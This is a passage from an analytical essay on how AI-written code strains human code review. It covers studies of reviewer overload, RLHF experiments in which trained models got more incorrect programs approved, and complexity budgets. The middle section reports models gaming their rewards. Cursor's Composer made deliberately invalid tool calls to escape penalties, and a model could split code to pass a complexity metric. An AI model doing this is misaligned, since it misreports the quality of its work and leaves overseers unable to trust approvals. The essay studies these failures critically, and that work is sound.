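Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers can each spare four hours a week for review, or 40 hours in total. A careful review takes ten minutes to work out the change's purpose and write comments, plus 12 seconds per line. After the team adopts AI tools, the number of changes rises by half and each change doubles in size. The last column shows what would happen if 80 of the 200 lines in each change were unnecessary and developers removed them.

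| Invented example | Before AI | With AI | With AI, unnecessary lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Lines per change | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Minutes per careful review | 30 | 50 | 34 |
| Hours needed | 30 | 75 | 51 |
| Hours available | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The team used to have ten hours to spare and is now 35 hours short. It could let the backlog grow by 35 hours a week, or nearly double the time it spends on review. If it does neither, reviewers have to rush every change or skip some. Spreading 40 hours evenly gives each change just under 27 minutes, or 5 seconds per line instead of 12. Reviewers could instead read 48 changes properly and approve the other 42 unread. If a careful review finds 60% of the flaws and an unread approval finds none, the share of flaws found that week falls to 32%.

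In this example, removing the unnecessary lines saves 24 hours and reduces the team's shortage from 35 hours to 11. The saving would be smaller if reviewers could skim those lines faster than the rest.

### More changes and larger ones

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines of code in each change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

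These are before-and-after figures from one company, but other sources report similar changes. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites an analysis by his employer, the developer-productivity company DX, in which the median pull request grew by 64%. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, half said the number per developer had risen by at least 25%, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from that last result.

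### Where review got slower

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, is the largest study of how companies respond. It uses data from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that companies use to track their engineering work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopting firms with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is valid if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

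In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November update, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

| After a firm adopts AI agents | Estimated change |
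|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

Unlike at Meta, most of the extra code seems to have come from more changes, not larger ones. Dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests suggests that the average change grew by only about 6%. Comments per line therefore rose too, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers had stopped paying attention. Two days before his summary, Woodruff had written that most teams overwhelmed by AI code start approving changes without properly reviewing them. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, though he suspects that companies paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

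The time to approval includes nights, weekends and time the reviewer spends on other work, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. More comments don't necessarily mean a higher detection rate either. If reviewers used to find 60% of flaws, and they now find 39% more flaws in changes that contain 60% more, their detection rate has fallen to about 52%. The larger share of changes needing revision suggests that the code may have been worse when it was submitted.

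The firms also can't expand review by assigning whoever is free. Reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. The 40 hours in the invented example are therefore optimistic, since only two or three of the ten developers may know a given part of the program.

### Where approval got easier

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had AI coding tools without spending limits, and the company reached the target in the tenth month.

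The additional changes were larger than earlier ones, and each reviewer handled about twice as many. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review. In the remaining human reviews, people increasingly approved changes without comment. They were probably reviewing less carefully because they had twice as many changes to review, although a careful reviewer may also have no comments, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems. The target may also have contributed, because it counted merged changes and thorough review delays merging.

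Open-source projects also show signs of less thorough review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while review comments per 1,000 lines fell by about half. If both figures applied to the same work, the total number of comments would still have risen by about 40% (2.83 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4). Reviewers may have been doing more work while checking each line less thoroughly. As in the Cisco study, fewer comments per line could also mean that there were fewer problems to find.

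AI agents may not be the only cause of the decline in code review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI assistants that left no trace in the project, so AI may still be part of the cause.

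### What reviewers say about the load

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 reviewers, most of whom they had chosen for heavy review loads, and all 24 described trouble keeping up with the volume and pace of changes. In the survey, 56% of respondents said that keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. The table gives some of the more specific answers.

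| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Code that reimplements existing functionality | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

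The rise in reimplemented functionality fits the redundancy that Huang and colleagues found in agents' changes, although it falls just short of statistical significance.

The interviews suggest that each change can take longer to review even if it is no larger. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but one said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work, because they can't tell how much of it the colleague has checked. Unnecessary code also takes time to discuss as well as to read. Another reviewer often finds additions in AI-written code that nobody seems to need, and when they ask the author whether the additions were intentional, the answer is often no.

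More than half of reviewers also said that review drained them more than before (56%, while 24% disagreed) and that they had less patience and focus for it (53%, while 19% disagreed). These answers depend on people's memories of how review used to feel. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those who struggle with review may have been more likely to respond.

Many reviewers have tried using AI to review code, but this has not removed the difficulty of keeping up. Of the survey respondents, 82% had tried it, and most of those who answered questions about its effects thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But Newman and colleagues found no association between AI review and less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more inclined to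 try it, so the result doesn't show that AI review is useless. After relying on AI, 46% said they feared at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

People can review AI-written code by hand without fully understanding it. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent rather than every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

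*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' accounts from blog posts, social media and pages from companies that sell review tools to build a theory of how AI affects review. According to Newman and colleagues, research of this kind points to possible effects on how plausible code looks, how much work reviewers have and how knowledge spreads. These accounts are useful for finding explanations to test, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people with a dramatic story or a product to sell are more likely to publish.

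A company can tell its developers to submit less, but the maintainers who run a public open-source project can be sent changes by anyone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* identified "fleet operators", accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. Fewer than 30% of their changes received a review, compared with about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. Maintainers may have ignored the rest or accepted them unread, and flaws would get through only if they accepted them.

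*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) is a survey about how reviewers decide which AI-written changes deserve a detailed reading. It lists signals they might use when a stranger submits what looks like AI-generated code:

- whether the person had joined the earlier discussion of the problem
- whether they responded when automated tests failed
- whether they adapted the generated code by hand

A maintainer can check most of these faster than she can read the change. But a newcomer with a sound fix may fail the first test, and someone with an AI agent can automate a reply to a failed test.

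### Waiting times and missed flaws

Most of this evidence concerns waiting times, comments and opinions. None of these studies could calculate the share of flaws that reviewers caught, because the total number of flaws in the changes was unknown. The closest substitute was checking for problems after the code was merged.

Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted AI agents, even though developers were producing more code. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that the rate of reverted changes stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. These results are fairly reassuring, because if overloaded reviewers had begun to miss many more serious flaws, at least some of those flaws would probably have shown up in these figures.

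But people can only report bugs they notice, and the Jellyfish data does not include outages. A flat revert rate also means about twice as many reverts if developers merge twice as many changes. The busiest months at that company came last, so flaws from those months had the least time to surface. The figures could even have stayed stable while the share of flaws that reviewers caught fell, if authors or automated tools were removing more flaws before human review began.

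Few companies could answer the question from their own records. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said it tracks no review metrics.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools had a much larger effect on coding than on finished software. With autonomous agents, saved edits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks. Review is probably one of them, but testing and deciding what to build also take people's time, and a single release can contain any number of edits.

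### Whether people should read all the code

One view is that if reviewers can't keep up with the volume of code, teams should rely on other checks instead, because reading code line by line was never the main safeguard. The experiments on small changes give this view some support, since experienced developers missed many flaws even in those.

Laycock's *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* responds to Houck, who had argued that automating review away would lose its other benefits, such as shared knowledge, collective ownership and training for junior engineers. Houck also thinks that much of the overload is self-inflicted. In a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of a change for the reviewer. But Houck doesn't want people to read more code, since developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review.

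Laycock agrees that these benefits matter but thinks review delivers them too late. Junior engineers would learn more by programming alongside an experienced colleague than by reading comments on finished work. Teams could agree on the architecture at a whiteboard and then write automated tests that enforce it. She argues that if AI agents produce ten times as much code and every line still waits for a senior engineer, the company has only created a large backlog. She also doubts that reading individual changes gives people much understanding of the whole system.

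Her proposal assumes that people will do this thinking earlier. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 44% of respondents said code authors now discuss design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. Some teams have started reviewing the design and the code together because AI makes prototypes so easy to build. People in a design meeting also can't see what an agent will later write. They may all agree that the shop should show delivery dates, but somebody still has to notice that the agent has added a second function for formatting them, and the usual automated checks often miss this kind of duplication.

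Chen and Stratton found many more pull requests but no clear rise in bug reports, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers are catching problems and sending them back. He sees slow review as a safeguard working under heavy load. He worries about the pressure to remove it, because the economists' model predicts that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. A company could shorten the time to approval with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving more code without reading it. Woodruff's argument is plausible, but without a count of missed flaws it remains an interpretation.

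Meta's RADAR system estimates how risky each code change is, has an AI model review the low-risk ones, runs automated checks and leaves the rest to people. Under the default settings, the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify for AI review, but for certain approved types of AI-written edit, the limit is the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues reported that RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes. These changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

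Those ratios are weak evidence of whether AI review is as good as human review, because RADAR selects changes it predicts are safe. These changes would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to a person.

Reviewing only selected changes could save a lot of time even if the selection is imperfect. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, reviewers could read 100 changes and see six of the ten. The other four would be among the 900 unread changes, and the team would have to rely on tests and automated review to stop them. Laycock's review by exception has the same trade-off and requires a way to pick the exceptions. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said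 that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

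## Whether training for human approval makes code harder to check

Reviewers could cope with more code if its flaws were easy to see, but according to premise 4, training can favour code that is hard to check. This worry applies mainly to RLHF, because people sometimes approve programs that don't work.

### How a reward for approval can reward mistakes

In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether people approve of it, and the reward used in training. Because the reward is modeled on people's approval, it reproduces their mistakes.

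Suppose people judge every program either correct or incorrect. The share they approve is

approval rate = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of programs that are correct, r is the share of correct programs that people wrongly reject, and f is the false approval rate, the share of incorrect programs that people judge correct. Developers want training to raise c. But the approval rate also goes up if f rises.

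In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 programs and gets 40 right. People approve 36 of the correct programs and 18 of the 60 incorrect ones, for a total of 54. The model could reach 63 approvals by getting another 15 programs right. It could also reach 63 without getting any more right, if its mistakes became harder to spot and people approved 27 of the incorrect programs. Both changes lead to the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier, even if neither the developers nor the model intend to deceive anyone.

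Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the approval rate can exceed the share of correct programs, c, by at most 1 − c, which would happen if people approved everything. A model that gets 95% of its programs right can gain at most five percentage points from false approvals, while one that gets 20% right could gain up to 80. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model. Better models reduce the risk on any given task, but people also give them harder tasks.

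### Ten students and two easy tests

Wen and colleagues tested this on APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a small coding model, to imitate the reference solutions. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning and compared its programs before and after this second stage.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs mostly by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Real correctness, defined as passing every test, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

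Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They had up to ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A correct and fully confident verdict earned them $9.

| | Before the second stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program, in seconds | 540 | 558 |

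The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students approved about three in ten incorrect programs before the second stage and almost five in ten after it. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of problems does not explain the increase.

Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs. With so few people, the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). They also wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, so they don't seem to have made less effort. However, they were already using nine of their ten minutes on average, which left them little time to slow down for harder code.

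Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for passing all the tests. It wrote more correct programs, and the false approval rate rose much less. The weak reward therefore probably caused most of the larger increase, though almost any training might raise the rate somewhat by removing a model's clumsiest mistakes and leaving subtler ones.

### Problems in the training set-up

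Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found limits that the original paper doesn't mention. During training, the set-up cut off each programming problem after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model received roughly a third of the problems without their endings. The set-up also limited the model's own programs to 384 tokens.

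The output limit may have favoured dense code, because a program over the limit would be incomplete and would probably fail its tests. A helper function uses tokens for its name, its parameters and each call to it, so the model might have stopped writing helper functions to save space, whatever people would have thought of the result. The missing text could also have had an effect, if the model added branches to cover requirements it had to guess. Chandna and colleagues did not measure how much either limit mattered, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programming.

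Wen and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a different task, in which they trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. After training, people approved more of its wrong answers. But the reward model had no access to the stories, and the model in training had only the beginning of each one. In more than 85% of cases, the beginning was not enough to determine the right answer, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

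Chandna and colleagues repeated the training after giving both models the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%.

They blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but one of their own checks suggests that other factors mattered. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its reward no longer rose at the expense of its accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove that pattern. This does little to support the original finding, since an effect that disappears after such modest changes may not occur in most real training.

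Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the two question-answering set-ups. They did not rerun the programming training or any of the human studies. There is therefore a serious objection to the programming result, but no failed replication of it.

Wen and colleagues replied in the December 2025 version of the critique. They consider the reward's flaws part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check a long article either. They also argue that many companies have to cut off long texts during training. Wen and colleagues say they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

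The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model that was never given the stories. It is less convincing for the 384-token limit on programs, since reviewers' lack of time doesn't restrict how long a program can be. Because the paper presents its training as standard practice, readers needed to know about both limits.

### Three claims in one result

The incorrect programs from the second stage had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than those from before it. The conclusion that training made the code complex and that the complexity fooled the students combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

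1. The trained model misled people more often.
2. Its incorrect programs were more complex.
3. The complexity is what misled people.

The experiment tested claim 1 directly by comparing the students' verdicts with the full set of tests. The critique doesn't change what the students approved, but it casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce a model like this one. The students also judged self-contained puzzles, whereas a reviewer at work usually sees a change to an existing project and can ask the author about it.

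Wen and colleagues also tested claim 2, but the output limit could explain their results. The two signs of complexity, fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity per function, may also reflect a single change. Three functions with two decision points each have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. Merged into one function, they have six decision points and a complexity of 7, although the program branches no more than before. Merging helper functions into larger ones would therefore raise the average complexity per function.

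The experiment did not test claim 3. Wen and colleagues think that students who couldn't follow a program's logic relied on running tests instead, and that the tests misled them. That may well have happened, but the researchers describe two other differences between programs written before and after training that could have misled students even if the code had been readable. The later incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while the earlier ones typically failed the first. The later ones also contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

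The reward alone would produce a similar result with the tests, because training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests and the students checked programs with a handful of easy tests. A tidy program with the same behaviour would have passed the students' tests too. Only a comparison of plain and complex versions of the same incorrect program, like the one that premise 5 needs, could show whether complexity had any further effect.

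### Convincing mistakes in simple code

Two more recent studies suggest that a mistake can be convincing without being complex. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions about what should be true of a function's result. An assertion is a short statement that a program can check automatically, for example that a list is sorted and contains no duplicates. The programmers saw the function and its description.

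Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the most extreme case, 92% accepted the correct assertion for a function and only 10% realised the incorrect one was wrong. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they let one through, so some false approvals may have come from stopping too early.

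The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 4.85 compared with 4.28 for the correct ones. Statistical analysis found no sign that this explained why people did worse on them. But a difference of about half a decision point could hardly have explained much, so the study shows only that people can miss mistakes for reasons other than complexity. In a follow-up with ten people who thought aloud, the easier assertions tended to be those they could compare with the function's description piece by piece.

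Zhou observed the effect of training for approval from an AI model instead of a person. A model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those judgements. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

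The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly structured and, on average, shorter than those it had accepted before. If padding or tangled reasoning had fooled the judge, the answers should have become longer or messier. When the same judge model had to commit to its own answer first, its false approval rate fell from 72% to 1%, even though the answers it was judging were no simpler.

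Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason in full, the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. An AI judge may also have different weaknesses from a person, who might get tired reading long code. The experiment therefore can't rule out that training for human approval would favour complexity.

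We can learn little about today's strongest models from either experiment with people. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used, and the students in the earlier experiment judged the work of a much smaller model. Current models may make fewer mistakes that people can catch with a simple test, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to find, but they may also write clearer code.

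### Whether people approve of complex code

Training for approval would favour complexity most directly if people liked complex code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) examines which of two AI responses developers chose in three situations: completing code as they typed, editing existing code on request, and chatting about code. For each situation, it compares about 500 choices developers made during their own work with the choices of 13 AI judges.

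Developers cared more about clear and explicit code than the AI judges did, in both code completion and code editing. In chat, developers preferred shorter explanations, while the judges preferred longer ones. This gives little reason to think developers reward complexity for its own sake.

The clearest code isn't always the shortest. In one example, a developer chose a version that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while most of the judges chose a more minimal one. Developers also didn't necessarily check that the code worked before choosing, so they could prefer a clearer version without noticing a flaw in it.

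The bigger problem may be that training often uses a reward model in place of people. Mittal and colleagues tested two small reward models as judges, which picked the response the developer had chosen 46% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A coding model trained with such a weak substitute could lose the clarity people wanted in its code, even though no one had approved of the change. Larger reward models trained specifically on code might do better.

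Training for human approval might also make code harder to check by making it longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the responses people prefer tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. That research mostly concerns general responses, where extra length often means more explanation. The effect might carry over to code, but some older models wrote functions about half as long as people's, which is a reason not to assume it does.

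### By-product or strategy

Complexity in a trained model's code could be a by-product of training that rewarded something else and did nothing to discourage complexity. Or it could be a strategy that the model uses because complex code gets its mistakes past people.

In the programming experiment, the complexity was almost certainly a by-product. Two automatic tests determined the reward, and no person read the programs during training. Those tests give the same result for a readable program and an unreadable one that behaves identically, so training could not favour code for confusing readers. With a reward model trained on people's verdicts, confusing code might in principle earn a higher reward, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

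This also means the result is as much about weak tests as about human approval. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes simulated coding environments as the main way to train models like Composer, Cursor's coding model. If the reward in such an environment depends only on passing tests, it doesn't penalize unnecessary complexity. Developers would also have to reward legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can check the code.

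Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception in their trained model. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the new model, the probe did little better than chance. That would make sense if the model had no intention to deceive, although probes can fail for other reasons. Either way, a tool that catches deliberate sabotage may miss mistakes that people overlook for ordinary reasons.

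A model can learn behaviour that looks strategic without anyone planning it, as Cursor found with Composer. The company also trains Composer on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid tool calls, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples didn't earn it a bad score. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

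Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who want their work done and react badly when it isn't. This is persuasive for problems that users notice. But one improvement they report is that users kept more of Composer's edits, and a user who overlooks a flaw will keep the edit too. Users' reactions are therefore a poor safeguard against code whose flaws are hard to see.

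They also give an example of the opposite change to the one in the programming experiment. A model penalized for complex functions can learn to split its code into artificially small ones, which improves its score on a complexity metric without making the program simpler.

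## Complexity budgets and automated metrics

A project can refuse code that is too long or too complex, however the model that wrote it was trained. A complexity budget is a limit a team sets in advance on how much size or complexity a change may add. Teams can apply such limits to single functions, whole changes or a project's growth over time.

In SlopCodeBench, the cyclomatic complexity of the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote rose from 13 to 92 over seven further steps, or about 11 per step. A limit of 15 added per change would have allowed an average step, but a limit of 10 per function would have stopped the program at the first step. A function limit doesn't stop an agent from adding fifty small functions a week, each well within the limit. To prevent that, a team needs to limit the growth of the project's total complexity, for example to 2% a month. Most published limits apply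 to functions and single changes.

### How an automated check works

Many projects already run automated tests on every change that somebody submits, and a complexity check can run alongside them.

1. The checking program reads the old and new versions of each edited file and lists the functions that the change adds or alters.
2. It calculates the measures the team has chosen, such as each function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of added lines and the number of edited files.
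3. It compares the results with the limits in a settings file.
4. If a result is over the limit, the program blocks the change, shows a warning, or asks the author for a justification that a reviewer then accepts or rejects.

Nobody can overlook a complexity limit that blocks a merge, but it also stops changes that have a good reason to be complex. A warning lets every change through, and people get used to seeing it. Asking for a justification when a change exceeds the limit is a compromise, though it gives the reviewer one more thing to read.

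Old code makes the comparison harder. Suppose a function already scores 14 and somebody fixes a flaw by adding one condition. A fixed limit of 10 would block the fix because of complexity the fix's author didn't write. The team could instead block only large increases, but then a function could keep growing in small steps, as the one in SlopCodeBench did.

### Limits on a function

The best-known limit is a cyclomatic complexity of 10, which McCabe (1976) called a "reasonable, but not magical, upper limit" in *A Complexity Measure*. He was mainly concerned with testing. Some companies limited programs by length (IBM's limit was 50 lines), but a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements has a cyclomatic complexity of 26 and can have 2²⁵ paths (about 33.5 million). Nobody would test more than a small fraction of them. With a limit of 10, programmers can test every independent path.

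Programmers who exceeded the limit had to split or rewrite the function. McCabe allowed one exception, for a large `case` statement that picks one of many independent options. His evidence was informal. He analysed 24 subroutines from a graphics system, some with scores above 50, and then learned that the project's members had picked them because they were troublesome. The ranking by complexity closely matched the members' ranking by reliability, but McCabe did not report whether a ranking by length would have matched it as well.

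Twenty years later, Watson and McCabe (1996) wrote guidance on the metric for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Structured Testing*. They kept 10 as the standard limit but noted that some organisations had successfully used limits as high as 15. They advised going above 10 only on projects with advantages such as experienced staff, a formal design and a comprehensive test plan. In their view, the most effective policy is to keep each function within the limit "or provide a written explanation of why the limit was exceeded". McCabe's company produced the guidance under a NIST contract, so it isn't an independent endorsement of his metric.

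*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) limits function length instead. A function should fit on one printed sheet, usually about 60 lines, so that a person can understand and check it as a unit. This is one of ten rules for safety-critical software, such as the code NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory writes for its missions. Another rule bans `goto` jumps and functions that call themselves, partly because checking tools can analyse simpler code more thoroughly. Holzmann thinks most coding guidelines have little effect because they contain over 100 rules, few of which a tool can check. He reports encouraging results from developers at the laboratory who tried his rules, but gives no figures.

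Watson and McCabe consider a limit on length "entirely inadequate". They describe one function with 282 lines and a complexity of 1, and another with 30 lines and a complexity of 28. A 60-line limit would allow the second function, and McCabe's complexity limit would allow the first, even though a reviewer still has to read all 282 lines. A team that worries about both kinds of function can use both limits.

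### Limits on a change

Google's *Small CLs* advises authors on the size of a change, which the company calls a CL. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but the guide sets no fixed limit and leaves the decision to the reviewer. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but too large if spread over 50. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Google's reason is that the author has known the code from the start, while the reviewer often has no context. Authors who can't make a change smaller should get the reviewers' consent before writing it.

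GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a smaller AI-written change if it touches more than five unrelated files, if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence, or if the agent has no plan. These rules of thumb are practitioners' judgements. The project histories that Rahman and colleagues analysed did not support any particular limit on the number of files.

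### Project policies on AI-written contributions

Open-source projects have recently begun writing rules for AI-written contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 such policies. About 83% permit or encourage AI-written code, usually with conditions, and 15% forbid it. The policies contain ten kinds of measure against low-quality AI contributions, none of which limits size or complexity. The most common are closing pull requests with little or no review (91 of 188 measures), banning users (39) and forbidding autonomous agents (26).

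Some projects have rules that come close to a complexity budget. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, complains of 1,000-line changes that are obviously AI-generated and add features nobody requested, and it requires advance approval for significant changes. Kilo Code, a coding assistant, asks contributors to keep at most three pull requests open at once.

Godot (2026), a game engine project, announced a ban on using AI to write "substantial" pieces of code. As Hora and colleagues note, Godot presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. To decide what is substantial, Godot also considers the code's complexity, the contributor's experience and the risk of accepting the change. Anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests needs permission to add a feature or restructure much code. Godot explains that AI has reduced the effort of writing a change but not of reviewing one, and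 that its volunteers find it demoralising to give feedback to a machine when they could be training a future maintainer.

LLVM, a compiler and tools project, uses a "golden rule" instead of a fixed number: the project should gain more from a contribution than maintainers spend on reviewing it. It advises contributors to make doubtful changes smaller, simpler or more useful, but considers these factors "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to maintainers. This is a good argument against relying on a budget alone, since a 1,000-line change that repairs a serious flaw may be more worth reviewing than a 20-line change that nobody needs.

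### McCabe's limit and the delivery fee

Both versions of the delivery-fee code are well under McCabe's limit, because the highest-scoring function in each has a complexity of 3. If the shop keeps adding fees, each with one simple condition, the plain version gets another `if` for each new fee and the layered version gets another rule class.

| Number of different fees | Plain version: lines | Plain version: highest complexity | Layered version: lines | Layered version: highest complexity |
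|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 59 | 3 |
| 11 | 22 | 11 (over the limit) | 64 | 3 |

At the eleventh fee, the check blocks the plain version, although it is about a third as long as the layered one. The layered version passes however many fees the shop adds, because each rule has its own tiny functions. The limit has some basis, since a function with ten conditions in a row takes some care to read, but it gives an author who wants to pass the check a reason to write the layered version.

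A check on the total complexity of the change would distinguish the two original versions (3 and 11), but it would also penalize a useful split. Godot's 15-line presumption also happens to separate them (6 lines and 24), but a threshold that low would flag many ordinary changes.

Redundant code can pass all of these limits. If an agent doesn't find an existing six-line fee function and writes a second one, the new function scores 3 and looks as good as the original. GitHub advises reviewers to search for an existing equivalent of every new helper function and to require authors to merge duplicates before the change is accepted. It also suggests asking for a justification of new helpers in agents' changes above a certain size. Requiring a justification acts as a budget for new functions, which fits the evidence on agents' code better than a limit on branching does.

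The limits would also miss the faulty test for orders of more than 50 euros, which should have been 50 or more.

### Whether complexity adds anything to size

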